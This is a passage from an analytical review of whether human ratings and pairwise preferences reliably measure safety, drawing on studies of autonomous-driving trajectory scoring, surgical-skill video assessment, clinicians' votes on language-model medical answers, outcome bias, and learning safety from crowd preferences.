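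The minimum makes low scores hard to interpret. In an example from Xu and colleagues, all three rated trajectories turned left, but the program turned right and received a 4. It would have received a 2 if it had closely followed a trajectory that raters had given a 2. A path that nobody rated can therefore score higher than one that raters judged to be bad, so a 4 may mean only that the program's path was unlike the rated ones.

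Waymo ranks programs by averaging their scores over 11 types of situation, such as construction sites and encounters with cyclists. Comparisons within separate scenes couldn't provide this average. But the average counts a point the same in every type of situation. A program that goes from 9 to 10 near a construction site and from 6 to 5 near cyclists keeps the same average, even if its overall safety changed.

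Xu and colleagues also checked the scores in a simulator where other road users could react to the car. The trajectory with the best Rater Feedback Score also did best on the simulator's measures 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the usual distance measure. This is stronger evidence of validity than the other two studies offer, since they compared human votes only with rules and models. However, the simulator's measures covered progress along the route as well as collisions and leaving the road, so they didn't measure safety alone. Agreement on the best trajectory also doesn't show that the gaps between ratings are meaningful.

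### The missing direct test

Traffic engineers have also long judged danger by eye, through traffic-conflict studies in which trained observers watch a junction, record near misses and often grade how serious each one was. None of the driving studies above used such observers or measured how well they agree. Good agreement would show that training can make ratings of danger reliable, but it would not show whether the same observers would do better if they chose the more dangerous of two near misses.

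Comparing Reasonable Crowd with Waymo's dataset can't settle that question, because the two used different scenes, raters and questions. No published study seems to have asked people both to rate and to compare the same driving clips for safety. Waymo's released ratings would be a convenient starting point, because they cover three trajectories at one moment in each of 479 clips, which would make 1,437 pairs. Researchers could ask new raters which trajectory in each pair was safer, ask others to rate the same trajectories for safety alone, and check both sets of answers against many simulated runs. They would also need to add pairs that are closer in quality, because Waymo chose its three trajectories to differ in quality, and both methods are likely to do well when one option is plainly worse.

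## What have studies of surgery found?

Surgical researchers have mostly used ratings, and only a few have asked people to choose between two clips. Hospitals record which patients had complications, so researchers can check whether the patients of higher-rated surgeons have fewer complications. The driving studies lack this kind of evidence.

### What the rating scales score

One of the two scales that recur in this research is the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS). A rater gives the surgeon 1 to 5 points for each of seven items: respect for tissue, time and motion, instrument handling, knowledge of instruments, use of assistants, flow of the operation, and knowledge of the procedure. The maximum score is 35, according to *Using the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS) global rating scale*, but researchers often drop or change items to suit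 the task.

The other scale is GEARS, the Global Evaluative Assessment of Robotic Skills. The version in *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* scores depth perception, use of both hands, efficiency, force sensitivity and control of the robot from 1 to 5 each, for a total of 5 to 25.

Respect for tissue and force sensitivity are the rating items closest to safety. *Enabling single-site laparoscopy* gives one version of the tissue item, in which a surgeon who often uses unnecessary force or damages tissue gets 1, a careful surgeon who occasionally causes accidental damage gets 3, and one who consistently keeps damage to a minimum gets 5.

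A surgeon can get a high total despite a low mark for respect for tissue. A surgeon with 1 on that item and 5 on every other item scores 31 out of 35, while a colleague with 4 on every item scores 28. Raters probably don't often give such uneven scores because of the *halo effect*, which *Skill Acquisition, Assessment, and Simulation in Minimal Access Surgery* describes as the influence of a rater's overall impression on the score for each component. So a 4 for respect for tissue may partly reflect how fluent the surgeon looked.

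### Why published reliability varies so much

In *Crowdsourcing Assessment of Surgeon Dissection of Renal Artery and Vein* (Powers, Boonjindasup and colleagues, 2016), at least three experts rated each of the 14 clips of kidney surgery. Their intraclass correlation (ICC) was only 0.38, despite their training. Reliability was 0.61 for the two surgeons who rated simulated prostate removals. They had trained by rating practice videos and discussing them until they agreed, but one still tended to score several points lower than the other.

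Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Development of a valid and reliable pterygium surgery assessment scale*, reported far higher figures. A pterygium is a growth on the surface of the eye, and surgeons in training often learn by removing one. Twenty senior surgeons watched eight videos and scored each one on 12 items, from 1 to 5. The items' ICCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.99.

Much of this gap comes from averaging. If a single rater has reliability R, the average of k raters has reliability

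kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

In *Deep learning-assisted near-real-time identification of the inferior mesenteric artery and vein*, 20 surgeons rated a computer program's labelling of blood vessels. The ICC of their ratings was 0.81 for a single surgeon and 0.99 for the average of all 20.

Zhang and colleagues don't state which kind of ICC they used, but their confidence intervals point to the average. For the item with the lowest ICC, 0.852, the published interval runs from 0.647 to 0.965. The standard formula gives that interval for an average of 20 raters, but about 0.70 to 0.96 for a single rater. The figure of 0.61 for the two prostate surgeons is an alpha, a measure that normally describes the raters' combined score and ignores any constant difference between them. Working backwards gives a rough reliability for one rater in each study:

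| Operation | Raters | Published reliability | Approximate reliability of one rater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney artery and vein | 3 or more experts | 0.38 | 0.38 at most |
| Simulated prostate removal | 2 surgeons | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Pterygium removal | 20 surgeons | 0.85 to 0.99 | 0.22 to 0.86, median 0.34 |

A single surgeon's rating was fairly unreliable in all three studies. The pterygium scale may still be somewhat more reliable than the other two, because its figures are for single items and theirs are for totals. Totals are usually more reliable, since errors on different items partly cancel. On a scale for cochlear implant surgery in *The Construct Validity and Reliability of an Assessment Tool for Competency*, ICCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.86 for the individual general items and reached 0.96 for all of them together.

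Zhang and colleagues also described each score concretely. For example, a resident who removes 60 to 80% of the growth's head from the cornea gets 3 for that item. Concrete wording doesn't guarantee a high ICC, though, because the ICC also depends on how much the surgeons differ. One item asks whether the resident wore a hat, mask and gloves. This should be easy to judge, but the item's ICC works out to only about 0.25 for one rater. Presumably nearly every resident wore all three, so raters had to distinguish wearing them "correctly" (4 points) from wearing them "smoothly" (5 points).

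Some video, such as footage from inside the urinary tract, may also show too little of the surgeon's technique for anyone to judge it. In *Crowdsourced assessment of ureteroscopy with laser lithotripsy video feed does not correlate with trainee experience*, five experts rated 30 videos of trainees breaking up stones in the urinary tract. The ICC for the overall score was below 0.001, so the experts showed essentially no agreement. Online workers rated the same videos and tended to give lower scores to the more senior trainees.

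Good agreement among raters can be misleading. In *Expanded access to video-based laparoscopic skills assessments*, 61 surgeons used the OSATS scale to rate two videos of a training exercise. They agreed substantially with each other (kappa 0.75), but their agreement with the scores of six experienced assessors was hardly better than chance (kappa 0.02).

### Crowds that overrate novices

In the kidney study, online workers' ratings still correlated at 0.82 with the experts' ratings. If one expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.38, the average of three experts' ratings has a reliability of about 0.65. Apart from chance, that average should correlate with any other measure at no more than about √0.65, or 0.81. The workers therefore agreed with the experts about as closely as was possible given the experts' own inconsistency.

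Two groups' scores can be highly correlated and still differ. In *Crowdsourced Assessment of Surgical Skill Proficiency in Cataract Surgery* (Paley, Grove and colleagues, 2021), five experts and more than 300 online workers rated cataract operations on a modified OSATS form. In the main set of 50 videos, the two groups' average scores had a correlation of 0.865. But the workers gave residents in all three years of training higher scores than the experts did, and they overrated novices the most.

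The workers overrated novices more than experienced surgeons, which narrowed the gap between the two groups' ratings. This need not change their order, so workers who had to choose the better of two operations might have avoided the error, but Paley and colleagues asked only for ratings.

The study corrected the crowd's ratings using the length of the operation. Length alone had a correlation of −0.927 with the experts' scores and predicted them slightly better than the crowd's ratings did. An equation combining length with the crowd's ratings accounted for 92% of the variation in the experts' scores. In a separate set of 28 videos, which followed residents through 180 operations, the equation accounted for 80%.

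This is a useful way to predict expert ratings, but it is weaker evidence about safety. Better surgeons may work faster, or the experts may have rewarded speed for its own sake. If raters reward speed, a surgeon who pauses to keep the needle away from a vessel will lose points for being careful.

### Choosing the better stitch or knot

Malpani and colleagues ran the fullest study so far of comparisons in surgery. Raters watched two short clips of suturing or knot-tying in full, then chose the one that showed more skill. After every ten pairs, they compared an obviously good performance with an obviously poor one, and anyone who chose wrongly was removed from the study.

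| | Untrained raters | Surgeons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of raters | 147 | 8 |
| Pairs judged | 360 | 120 |
| Average agreement | 81% | 88% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy of a program trained on their choices | 85% | 89% |

The untrained raters, mostly students, finished within three days, while the surgeons took about four weeks. The surgeons agreed more, but the percentages overstate agreement. Each percentage is the share of raters who chose the more popular clip, which can't fall below half. Three surgeons could judge each pair, so their share can't fall below two-thirds. Three raters choosing at random would average 75%, and 11, the usual number in the untrained group, would average about 62%. The kappas, which account for chance, show only moderate agreement in both groups.

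Most untrained raters chose the same clip as most surgeons in 83% of the 120 pairs that both groups judged. When Malpani and colleagues counted only answers that raters marked "very confident", agreement between the groups rose to 87%, so confidence was somewhat informative. But raters within each group hardly agreed on how confident to be about each pair. Kappa for the confidence levels was close to zero among the untrained raters and 0.22 among the surgeons.

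Malpani and colleagues then used the choices to train a program to pick the better of two clips. The program received up to 16 measurements for each clip, such as how long the manoeuvre took and how far the instruments travelled, but no video. Its accuracy was slightly above the agreement among raters, but the two figures describe different pairs. The researchers trained the program only on the 75 of 120 shared pairs where at least 75% of the very confident raters agreed, and they seem to have tested it on these easier pairs too.

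To give a clip a score, the program compares it with every clip of the same type in a library:

percentile score = clips it beats / clips in the library

If the program ranks a knot above 108 of the 135 first knots in the library, the knot scores 80%. This method is simpler than fitting a Bradley–Terry model, but it counts a narrow win the same as a clear one. Like the percentiles for the furniture and bicycle clips, the score also depends on which other clips are in the set.

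Malpani and colleagues tested these percentile scores by using them to predict the expert's total for the whole session, on a scale from 6 to 30. The typical error was 5.54 points, or 0.85 standard deviations. Predicting the average total for every session would give an error of about one standard deviation, so the percentile scores explained only about 28% of the variation. Some of the error may have come from the totals, because each was given by a single expert and covered three repetitions of the task.

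A program trained on surgeons' choices and one trained on untrained raters' choices predicted very similar totals, with a correlation of at least 0.84. This suggests that untrained raters could replace surgeons for this task with little effect on the results. But both programs used the same measurements, which would make their totals similar even if the two groups disagreed about many clips.

The study can't show whether comparing works better than rating, because the expert rated whole sessions rather than separate clips. Malpani and colleagues called this an open question. Later researchers have trained programs to compare surgical performances, as in *Who's Better?* (2017) and *Ranking surgical skills using an attention-enhanced Siamese network* (2022), but no published study seems to have asked people to both rate and compare the same surgical clips. Ratings are still common in new work.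 For example, *SurgSkill-Bench* (2026), a test for programs that assess surgical videos, uses OSATS scores averaged over two or more experts.

### A robot that learned from rankings

Researchers can also use comparisons to train a robot to operate. In *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery*, Karimi, Ho and colleagues (2024) trained a robot to perform electrocautery, in which a surgeon cuts tissue with an electrically heated tool. The robot had to find the point where one piece of tissue was attached to another and cut it free.

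The researchers' reward model gives a number to each moment of a trajectory. These numbers add up to the trajectory's hidden score in a Bradley–Terry model, which they fitted to known rankings. The robot then practises in simulation to find movements with a high total.

No person ranked the trajectories. A program generated partly random movements, and a formula ranked them by how close the tool came to an attachment point. At each moment, the formula gave

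1 / (d² + ε)

where d is the distance from the tool to the nearest remaining attachment point and ε is a small constant that stops the value from becoming infinite. Force, heat and nearby blood vessels don't enter the formula. A trajectory that passed through an artery on its way to the right point would lose nothing for it.

A robot that learned from rankings succeeded about 80% of the time in two simulated tasks: touching two spheres and reaching a hidden attachment point under a sheet of tissue. Robots trained directly on the ranking formula did only slightly better, succeeding about 85% and nearly 90% of the time. Reaching 80% took 815 comparisons in the tissue task and 6,525 in the sphere task. A full ranking of 30 trajectories gives 435 comparisons, so people wouldn't necessarily have to judge each pair separately.

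Karimi and colleagues also tried the robot on beef muscle. In five of seven attempts, it reached the attachment point and cut the tissue. In the other two, it stopped just short, and the camera data didn't resemble the simulated data it had trained on. The robot had learned to reach the point, and a preset side-to-side motion then did the cutting.

The experiment shows that a robot can learn a surgical movement from rankings that never contradict one another. The kappas of 0.41 and 0.55 for stitches and knots suggest that human rankings would be less consistent. Karimi and colleagues left it to future work to determine how well non-experts would rank the trajectories and how much their mistakes would affect the robot.

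### Questions about safety itself

Surgical raters have seldom been asked to judge safety directly. Lay raters in the prostate study answered a question that came close, "Would you trust this doctor to perform robot-assisted surgery on you?" They said yes after 49% of the videos by novices, 52% of those by experienced robotic surgeons who were new to the operation, and 52% of those by surgeons who specialised in it. The novices had never performed robotic surgery on a patient. The answers differed little between the groups, though trust covers more than safety.

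Zhang and colleagues considered including complications during the operation on their rating scale, which would have been the item most directly about harm. Five of the 19 experts they consulted wanted to remove it because they thought raters would probably judge it inaccurately, and it isn't in the final version.

Narrower questions may work better. Raters using the cochlear implant scale judged whether the surgeon had left a layer of bone over the facial nerve, and the ICC for that item was 0.85. The item concerns a specific danger, and raters can see the answer on the screen, but it is still an absolute rating. No published study seems to have asked people which of two surgical clips was safer, so the case for using surgical comparisons as evidence about safety depends on how closely skill is related to harm.

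### Do better-rated surgeons harm fewer patients?

The best-known evidence comes from Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*. Twenty surgeons in Michigan each submitted one video of themselves performing a keyhole gastric bypass, an operation for severe obesity. At least ten other surgeons, who didn't know who was operating, rated each video from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared the ratings with the records of 10,343 patients. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures*, a systematic review, gives the results for the top and bottom quarters:

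| | Top-rated quarter | Bottom-rated quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with complications | 5.2% | 14.5% |
| Patients who died | 0.05% | 0.26% |
| Length of operation | 98 min | 137 min |

These are large differences to predict from one video per surgeon. Averaging the ratings helped, because the average of ten ratings would have a reliability of about 0.86 when a single rater's is only 0.38. But each quarter contained just five surgeons, and having thousands of patients doesn't make up for having so few surgeons. The surgeons also chose which video to submit. *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, a study of kidney operations, acknowledges that self-selected videos may have distorted its scores.

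Higher skill may not have caused all of the difference either. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* groups surgeons by the same kind of gastric bypass rating, and the top group performed 240 obesity operations a year, compared with 105 for the bottom group. Practice may have made the top group more skilful, but busy surgeons may also work in hospitals with more experienced nurses and better aftercare.

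Other studies have also linked surgeons' skill to complication rates. The systematic review includes a study of 171 patients who had part of the colon removed. Complications followed 8.7% of operations by surgeons who had passed a video assessment and 25% of operations by surgeons who had failed it. *Evolution of the digital operating room* describes a 2020 study of 17 surgeons that attributed over 25% of the variation in complication rates to differences in skill.

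A surgeon's skill rating on one operation doesn't always predict complications in another, as *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), a letter responding to Birkmeyer and colleagues, warned. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* tested this with sleeve gastrectomy, which treats obesity by removing part of the stomach. Surgeons with top, middle and bottom ratings for gastric bypass had complication rates of 5.7%, 6.4% and 5.5% for the sleeve operation, which did not differ significantly.

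Rating videos of the sleeve operation itself gave mixed results. In *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, ratings were not significantly related to overall complications, but patients of top-rated surgeons had less bleeding, fewer obstructions and fewer repeat operations. Severe complications were very rare for all the surgeons, so greater skill could not reduce them by much. The top-rated surgeons were also much more likely to reinforce the line of staples and to check their work with an internal camera. Some of their advantage may therefore have come from choosing a better technique, which raters would miss if they judged only how smoothly the surgeon worked.

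All these studies compare surgeons. A few researchers have instead linked the video of an operation to what happened to that patient. One study in the systematic review looked at 20 rectal cancer operations and found a correlation of 0.61 between the number of errors on the video and the amount of blood the patient lost.

Nobody has done the same for clips of single stitches, and it would be hard to do. Suppose researchers paired each operation by a top-rated surgeon with one by a bottom-rated surgeon, and complications occurred at the rates Birkmeyer and colleagues found. In about 82% of pairs, both patients or neither would have a complication, so the outcome wouldn't favour either surgeon. In about 14%, only the bottom-rated surgeon's patient would have one, and in about 4%, only the top-rated surgeon's patient would. A rater who always chose the better surgeon would therefore seem wrong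 in about a quarter of the pairs where the outcomes differed. Checking choices between stitches would take far more patients, because a single stitch contributes only a small part of an operation's risk.

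## When is the preferred option not the safer one?

Averaging over many raters removes errors that differ between raters, but not errors they share. Suppose that, on the Bradley–Terry scale, the slow pass by the van is 1 unit ahead of the wide pass on safety, and the wide pass is 4 units ahead on the time it saves. If researchers ask for an overall preference and raters count both safety and time, the wide pass comes out 3 units ahead and 95% of raters choose it. Two raters picked at random will agree about 90% of the time. With a thousand more raters, researchers could measure the 3-unit gap more precisely, but the slow pass would still be safer.

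Asking raters only about safety should stop them from giving a trajectory credit for saving time. But most raters can still make the same mistake, such as missing a cyclist or assuming a manoeuvre was safe because it ended without harm.

### Clinicians choosing between written answers

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) examines preference and safety in written medical advice, not surgical trajectories. It analyses 26,804 comparisons of answers that 13 AI language models gave to clinical questions. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries chose the better of two answers without knowing which models had written them. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several qualities, including accuracy and harmlessness (avoiding dangerous recommendations). A rating of −1 or −2 counts as a failure.

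Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. Their most direct evidence comes from about 5,160 of the comparisons, in which the same clinician chose an answer and rated both. Subtracting their published figures from one another gives the full breakdown:

| Clinician's rating of the chosen answer | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher than the rejected answer | 54.0% | 61.0% |
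| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

The paper emphasises that in 46.0% of votes the chosen answer was no more harmless than the rejected one. Most of those votes were ties, which are common on a five-point scale. A clinician who thinks two answers are equally harmless has to choose on other grounds, which isn't a mistake about safety. When the harmlessness ratings differed, clinicians chose the answer they rated more harmless in 93% of votes (54 of every 58). The equivalent figure for accuracy was about 97%.

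The 93% may be too high because the same clinician made both judgements, and liking an answer may have led them to rate it as more harmless, which is the halo effect again. Nobody checked the ratings against harm to patients. Someone who sees only the votes also can't tell which answers tied on harmlessness, so if they read every win as "less harmful", they would be claiming a difference that the clinician didn't record in 42% of cases.

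### Models that answered different questions

The paper's other main evidence concerns whole models. Elhassan and colleagues ranked them by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, then compared the ranking with each model's failure rate. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the paper calls "more conservative".

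That contrast is a weak example of preference favouring the less safe model, because Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked second. The two models' scores, 0.82 and 0.73, are so close that the leader should win only about 52% of direct comparisons, and their confidence intervals overlap. Clinicians liking two models about equally would still be worrying if one failed two and a half times as often on the same questions, but the models didn't all answer the same questions.

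Clinicians in different specialties chose models that suited their work, and models that can read images received more of the difficult image-based cases. Electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity, were especially hard, and clinicians marked 89.9% of the answers about them as failures on accuracy or harmlessness. The five models that answered ECG questions had overall accuracy failure rates of 26% to 42%, while the other seven in the results table had rates of 0% to 18%.

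When models answer different mixes of questions, the preferred model can have a higher failure rate even if every clinician always picks the safer answer. Suppose two models answer only ECG questions, and one fails on 85% of them and the other on 95%. The first will tend to win their comparisons and earn the higher preference score. Its failure rate will still be far higher than that of a model that often loses on easy questions. Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge the uneven mix and warn against using their results to rank the models by safety, but the uneven mix also weakens their case that preference and safety diverge.

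The paper also has some inconsistencies. Its chart gives a correlation of −0.61 between preference score and harmlessness failure rate, but the correlation calculated from the scores of the 12 models in its results table is about −0.06, or practically no relationship. Using the models' ranks doesn't reproduce −0.61 either. With only 12 models, a result of −0.06 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The text also mentions negative average harmlessness scores among the most preferred models, but every model's average in the table is positive.

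### The influence of length and clarity

There is stronger evidence that clinicians responded to more than safety. They tended to choose the longer answer. Elhassan and colleagues used a pseudo-R² to test how well length and other features predicted the votes. This measure is 0 when a model's predictions are no better than guessing and 1 when it predicts every vote with certainty.

| Features used to predict the vote | Pseudo-R² |
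| --- | --- |
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Refusing to answer or referring the case on | 0.0002 |
| All of these | 0.731 |

The first two figures add up to far more than 0.731, so the two groups of features overlap heavily. Answers that clinicians rated as accurate and harmless also tended to be clear and complete. The paper's claim that surface features outweigh safety therefore rests on a small difference between overlapping measures. It also depends on counting completeness as a surface feature, even though an incomplete answer may leave out a warning.

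But adding length, clarity and completeness to the safety ratings raises the figure from 0.551 to 0.731, so clinicians' votes depended on more than the accuracy and harmlessness they had recorded. The votes may partly have reflected differences in safety too small to show up on a five-point scale, but a preference for polished writing is at least as likely.

Preferring long answers could be dangerous, because they failed more often. Clinicians' ratings imply a harmlessness failure rate of 49.7% for long answers and 22.6% for short ones. No model's overall rate is above 18%, so these figures can't be averages of the models' overall rates, and the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size. Long answers may also be more common for difficult questions, which could explain part of the difference. Still, a developer who trained a model on votes that favor long answers might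 teach it to write more without making it safer.

The share of answers that failed on accuracy or harmlessness was 0.5% in endocrinology and 38.2% in pathology. A preference ranking would have hidden these rates because it shows only how models compare.

As a partial remedy, Elhassan and colleagues suggest reversing the vote whenever a clinician rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then refitting the Bradley–Terry model. Judging by the subset with both votes and ratings, this would reverse at most about 6% of votes. Models that swapped places in the ranking as a result were probably close to begin with. The remedy works only if researchers have collected safety ratings alongside the preferences.

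### What raters believe about the car

In driving, a rater's preference also depends on how capable they think the car is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, the source of the earlier example about overtaking a slow driver, describes an experiment that tested this by randomly assigning 259 people to three groups. One group first watched a video of the car obeying traffic laws, avoiding obstacles and overtaking a slower car. Another watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a control group saw neither video.

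Each participant then compared 15 pairs of simulated drives. Both drives in a pair were legal, followed the same route and lasted the same amount of time. One was more cautious, and the other got further but left less room for error. Participants said which drive they preferred and how confident they were.

People who had watched the crashes leaned more towards the cautious drives than those who had watched the competent driving (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta was 0.31, so a random member of the first group would lean further towards caution than one from the second about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. The control group didn't differ significantly from either, so it's unclear whether the crashes made people more cautious, the good driving made them less cautious, or both.

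The result is also less secure than it looks from the p-value. Only 146 people passed the attention checks, and the researchers analysed 46 from each group. They kept only the answers that people gave with extreme confidence. The videos could have changed people's confidence as well as their preferences, so filtering by confidence may have altered the difference between the groups.

The paper adapts the Bradley–Terry model to explain such choices, so that each drive's score depends on how good its actions would be if the car went on to drive as the rater expects. In the simplest example, a safe move has a value of zero, while a risky move leads to either a win or an equally large loss, depending on what the machine does next. A rater should prefer the risky move only if they expect the machine to choose the win more than half the time.

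Both groups may therefore have reasoned sensibly from what they had seen. Overtaking is reasonable for a car that reliably gets back into its lane, but not for one that drifts. Training a car on these preferences is dangerous if the car is less capable than the raters assumed.

The researchers simulated this mismatch on a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares, using computer-generated preferences. In one version, the machine's moves had 50% random noise. The machine averaged −7.36 points when the simulated rater assumed the right amount of noise. It averaged −8.45 when the rater assumed perfect control, because it then walked near the cliffs and often fell off.

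Trusting the machine too little also led to worse results. A machine with perfect control averaged 7.92 when the rater trusted it and 3.47 when the rater assumed 50% noise. But accurate beliefs didn't always give the best result. A machine with 10% noise did better when the rater assumed it had perfect control.

The human participants gave overall preferences, so we don't know whether the videos would also have changed their answers to "Which drive was safer?" They probably would have, because a rater who imagines the same overtaking manoeuvre a thousand times has to imagine a particular driver performing it.

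### Lucky endings

A clip's ending can also mislead raters. If a needle passes two millimetres from a vessel and nothing bleeds, raters may judge the stitch safe because it turned out well. This is *outcome bias*, the tendency to let a result affect how we judge a decision when the result gives no relevant information about how good the decision was.

Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated the bias with medical decisions in an experiment with only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). Everyone read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Either the man or his physician decided to go ahead, and the operation either succeeded or failed. Participants rated the decision from −3 (incorrect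 and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

| Who made the decision | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

Each person read only one version, and every version gave the same 8% risk. Those who read that the operation failed therefore learned nothing new about whether the risk had been worth taking. Most participants thought the outcome should count in judging the decision, so many of them may have used it deliberately. But even those who said it shouldn't count gave ratings about 0.64 standard deviations higher after a success.

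Expertise doesn't remove the bias. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* describes an experiment in which 62 doctors who supervise trainee general practitioners scored trainees' diagnostic decisions in six written cases, each with two versions that differed only in the final sentence. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly, where 5 or below means insufficient.

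Learning from an outcome is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is relevant if the judge can infer from it something about what the decision-maker knew. It can also be evidence about an unknown risk. Suppose a rater thinks a manoeuvre injures somebody either once in 10,000 runs or once in 100,000, and considers the two rates equally likely. After seeing an injury, the rater should consider the higher rate ten times as likely as the lower one. After a harmless run, the odds should change by less than one part in 10,000. Raters therefore have good reason to lower their opinion of a manoeuvre after an injury, but almost no reason to raise it after a harmless run.

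Comparing two clips may help when both end harmlessly, because any undeserved credit for the ending goes to both and should largely cancel. It helps less when the endings differ. One surgeon may drive the needle close to a vessel without causing harm, while another stays well away from it but causes bleeding because of a hidden abnormality. All the raters see the same endings, so outcome bias will tend to push them all towards the first surgeon.

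In the original experiment by Baron and Hershey, each person judged the same decisions with both endings. The effect was 0.21 to 0.53 standard deviations, compared with 0.77 to 1.1 in the repeat by Aiyer and colleagues, although the two sets of figures were calculated slightly differently. Some of the original participants said they remembered their earlier rating and gave it again, but raters who compare two different stitches have no earlier rating to repeat.

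### Recovering safety from general preferences

People who disagree about speed, comfort and route may still agree that a car shouldn't hit anyone. If so, a machine might learn safety from their overall preferences without anybody asking about it. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, develop a method for doing this. They assume that each user scores a trajectory by adding up two parts at every step:

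score for a step = what this user wants + shared safety penalty

The shared penalty is −K if the action is unsafe and 0 if it isn't. If a trajectory has L steps and each user's own wishes can add or subtract at most M points per step, those wishes can separate two trajectories by at most 2LM points. If K is larger than that, every user prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one. With 50 steps and a maximum of 1 point per step, for example, any K above 100 is enough. Lin and Brown prove that a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons from such users will also rank every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

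The fitted scores also reflect what users want apart from safety, and are weighted towards the users who supplied the most comparisons. A developer who adds these scores to the goals of a new task may therefore push the machine towards what those users wanted instead. In one simulation, most of the data came from users who wanted the machine to stand still, and the reward model scored standing still too highly.

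To avoid this, Lin and Brown use the comparisons to learn behaviours instead of one overall score. A program infers each user's type from their choices and learns a skill that suits each type. On a new task, the machine can choose only which skill to use at each moment. Since each skill should avoid whatever all the users consider unsafe, a mixture of skills should avoid it too.

They tested two versions of the method on six simulated tasks, in which a ball or a simple robot had to move towards a goal while avoiding hazards or keeping to a speed limit. In the table, a task score of 1 means the method scored as well as a machine that knew the true safety rule. Violations are relative to those of a machine that pursued only the task.

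| Training method | Average task score | Average safety violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task and true safety rule | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Task and preference scores, weighted equally | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills learned from preferences | 0.92 to 0.93 | 0.02 to 0.03 |

The skills prevented nearly all the violations and reduced performance slightly. They did worst on a task with randomly placed hazards, where one version still had 17% as many violations as a machine that did not account for safety. In a small language test, where the machine chose between prepared responses to a single query, the method avoided all harmful responses but scored 0.75 on the task, compared with 0.95 for a machine trained only on the task.

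In the six control tasks, Lin and Brown generated the preferences from formulas that already contained the safety penalty, instead of collecting them from people. The results therefore show that the method can recover a shared safety rule when the preferences contain one, but not that people's preferences contain one.

The assumption fits some cases better than others. Nearly everyone who noticed a collision would prefer a drive without one. But both passes by the van carry some risk, and neither is simply safe or unsafe. The drivers in the belief experiment also seem to have weighed caution against progress, and how they weighed them depended on which video they had seen. A fixed penalty that outweighs everything else cannot represent this trade-off.

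Mistaken votes are another problem. When Lin and Brown reversed some preferences at random, safety violations increased but task performance hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only task performance would not have noticed. Human mistakes may do more damage than random ones because they are likely to cluster in cases where the danger is hard to see, as with the cyclist in the survey by Pohl and colleagues. If most raters had missed the cyclist, a model fitted to their votes would have ranked the drive with the collision as the better one.

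## Can comparisons show that a trajectory is safe enough?

Suppose raters judge only safety, notice every cyclist and aren't swayed by lucky outcomes. Their choices will identify the safer trajectory in each pair, but that trajectory may still be unacceptable.

Imagine two pairs of drives. In the first pair, one drive would injure somebody in 1 run out of 10 and the other in 1 out of 5. In the second pair, the risks are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 50,000. Suppose also that raters respond to the ratio between two risks, so that a drive loses two-thirds of the time to one that is half as dangerous. The votes, and the Bradley–Terry gap of ln 2 = 0.69, are then the same for both pairs:

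| | Risk of the safer drive | Risk of the other drive | Raters who choose the safer drive | Injuries avoided in 100,000 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First pair | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 | 20 of 30 | 10,000 |
| Second pair | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 20 of 30 | 1 |

The winning drive in the first pair is too dangerous to repeat, while even the losing drive in the second may be acceptable. Comparing drives across the two pairs would show that the second pair is safer, but not where acceptable driving begins, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. A comparison can show that the winning drive is acceptable only if somebody has already accepted the losing drive on other evidence.

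Such a reference point is an *anchor*, an item or event with a known safety status that fixes a point on an otherwise relative scale. With two anchors of known risk, researchers could even convert scores into risks. If a drive with a risk of 1 in 1,000 scored 0 and one with a risk of 1 in 100,000 scored 4, a drive that scored 2 would have a risk of about 1 in 10,000. This works only if scores change linearly with the logarithm of the risk, which may not hold because raters can't see every difference in risk. Few drives have a known risk, so researchers have used cruder anchors.

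### Anchoring the scale to crashes

The moment of impact is a convenient anchor because nobody disputes that it is dangerous. Li and colleagues used it to train a program that scores the risk at each moment of a drive, with higher scores for more danger. The program receives 13 measurements of the car and one nearby vehicle, including their speeds and the gap between them. They trained it on 180 sequences around a crash or near-crash and 129 sequences of ordinary driving, all from the 100-Car recordings.

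No human compared any of these moments. Instead, Li and colleagues generated about 10,000 pairs for each round of training, using three assumptions about which moment is riskier:

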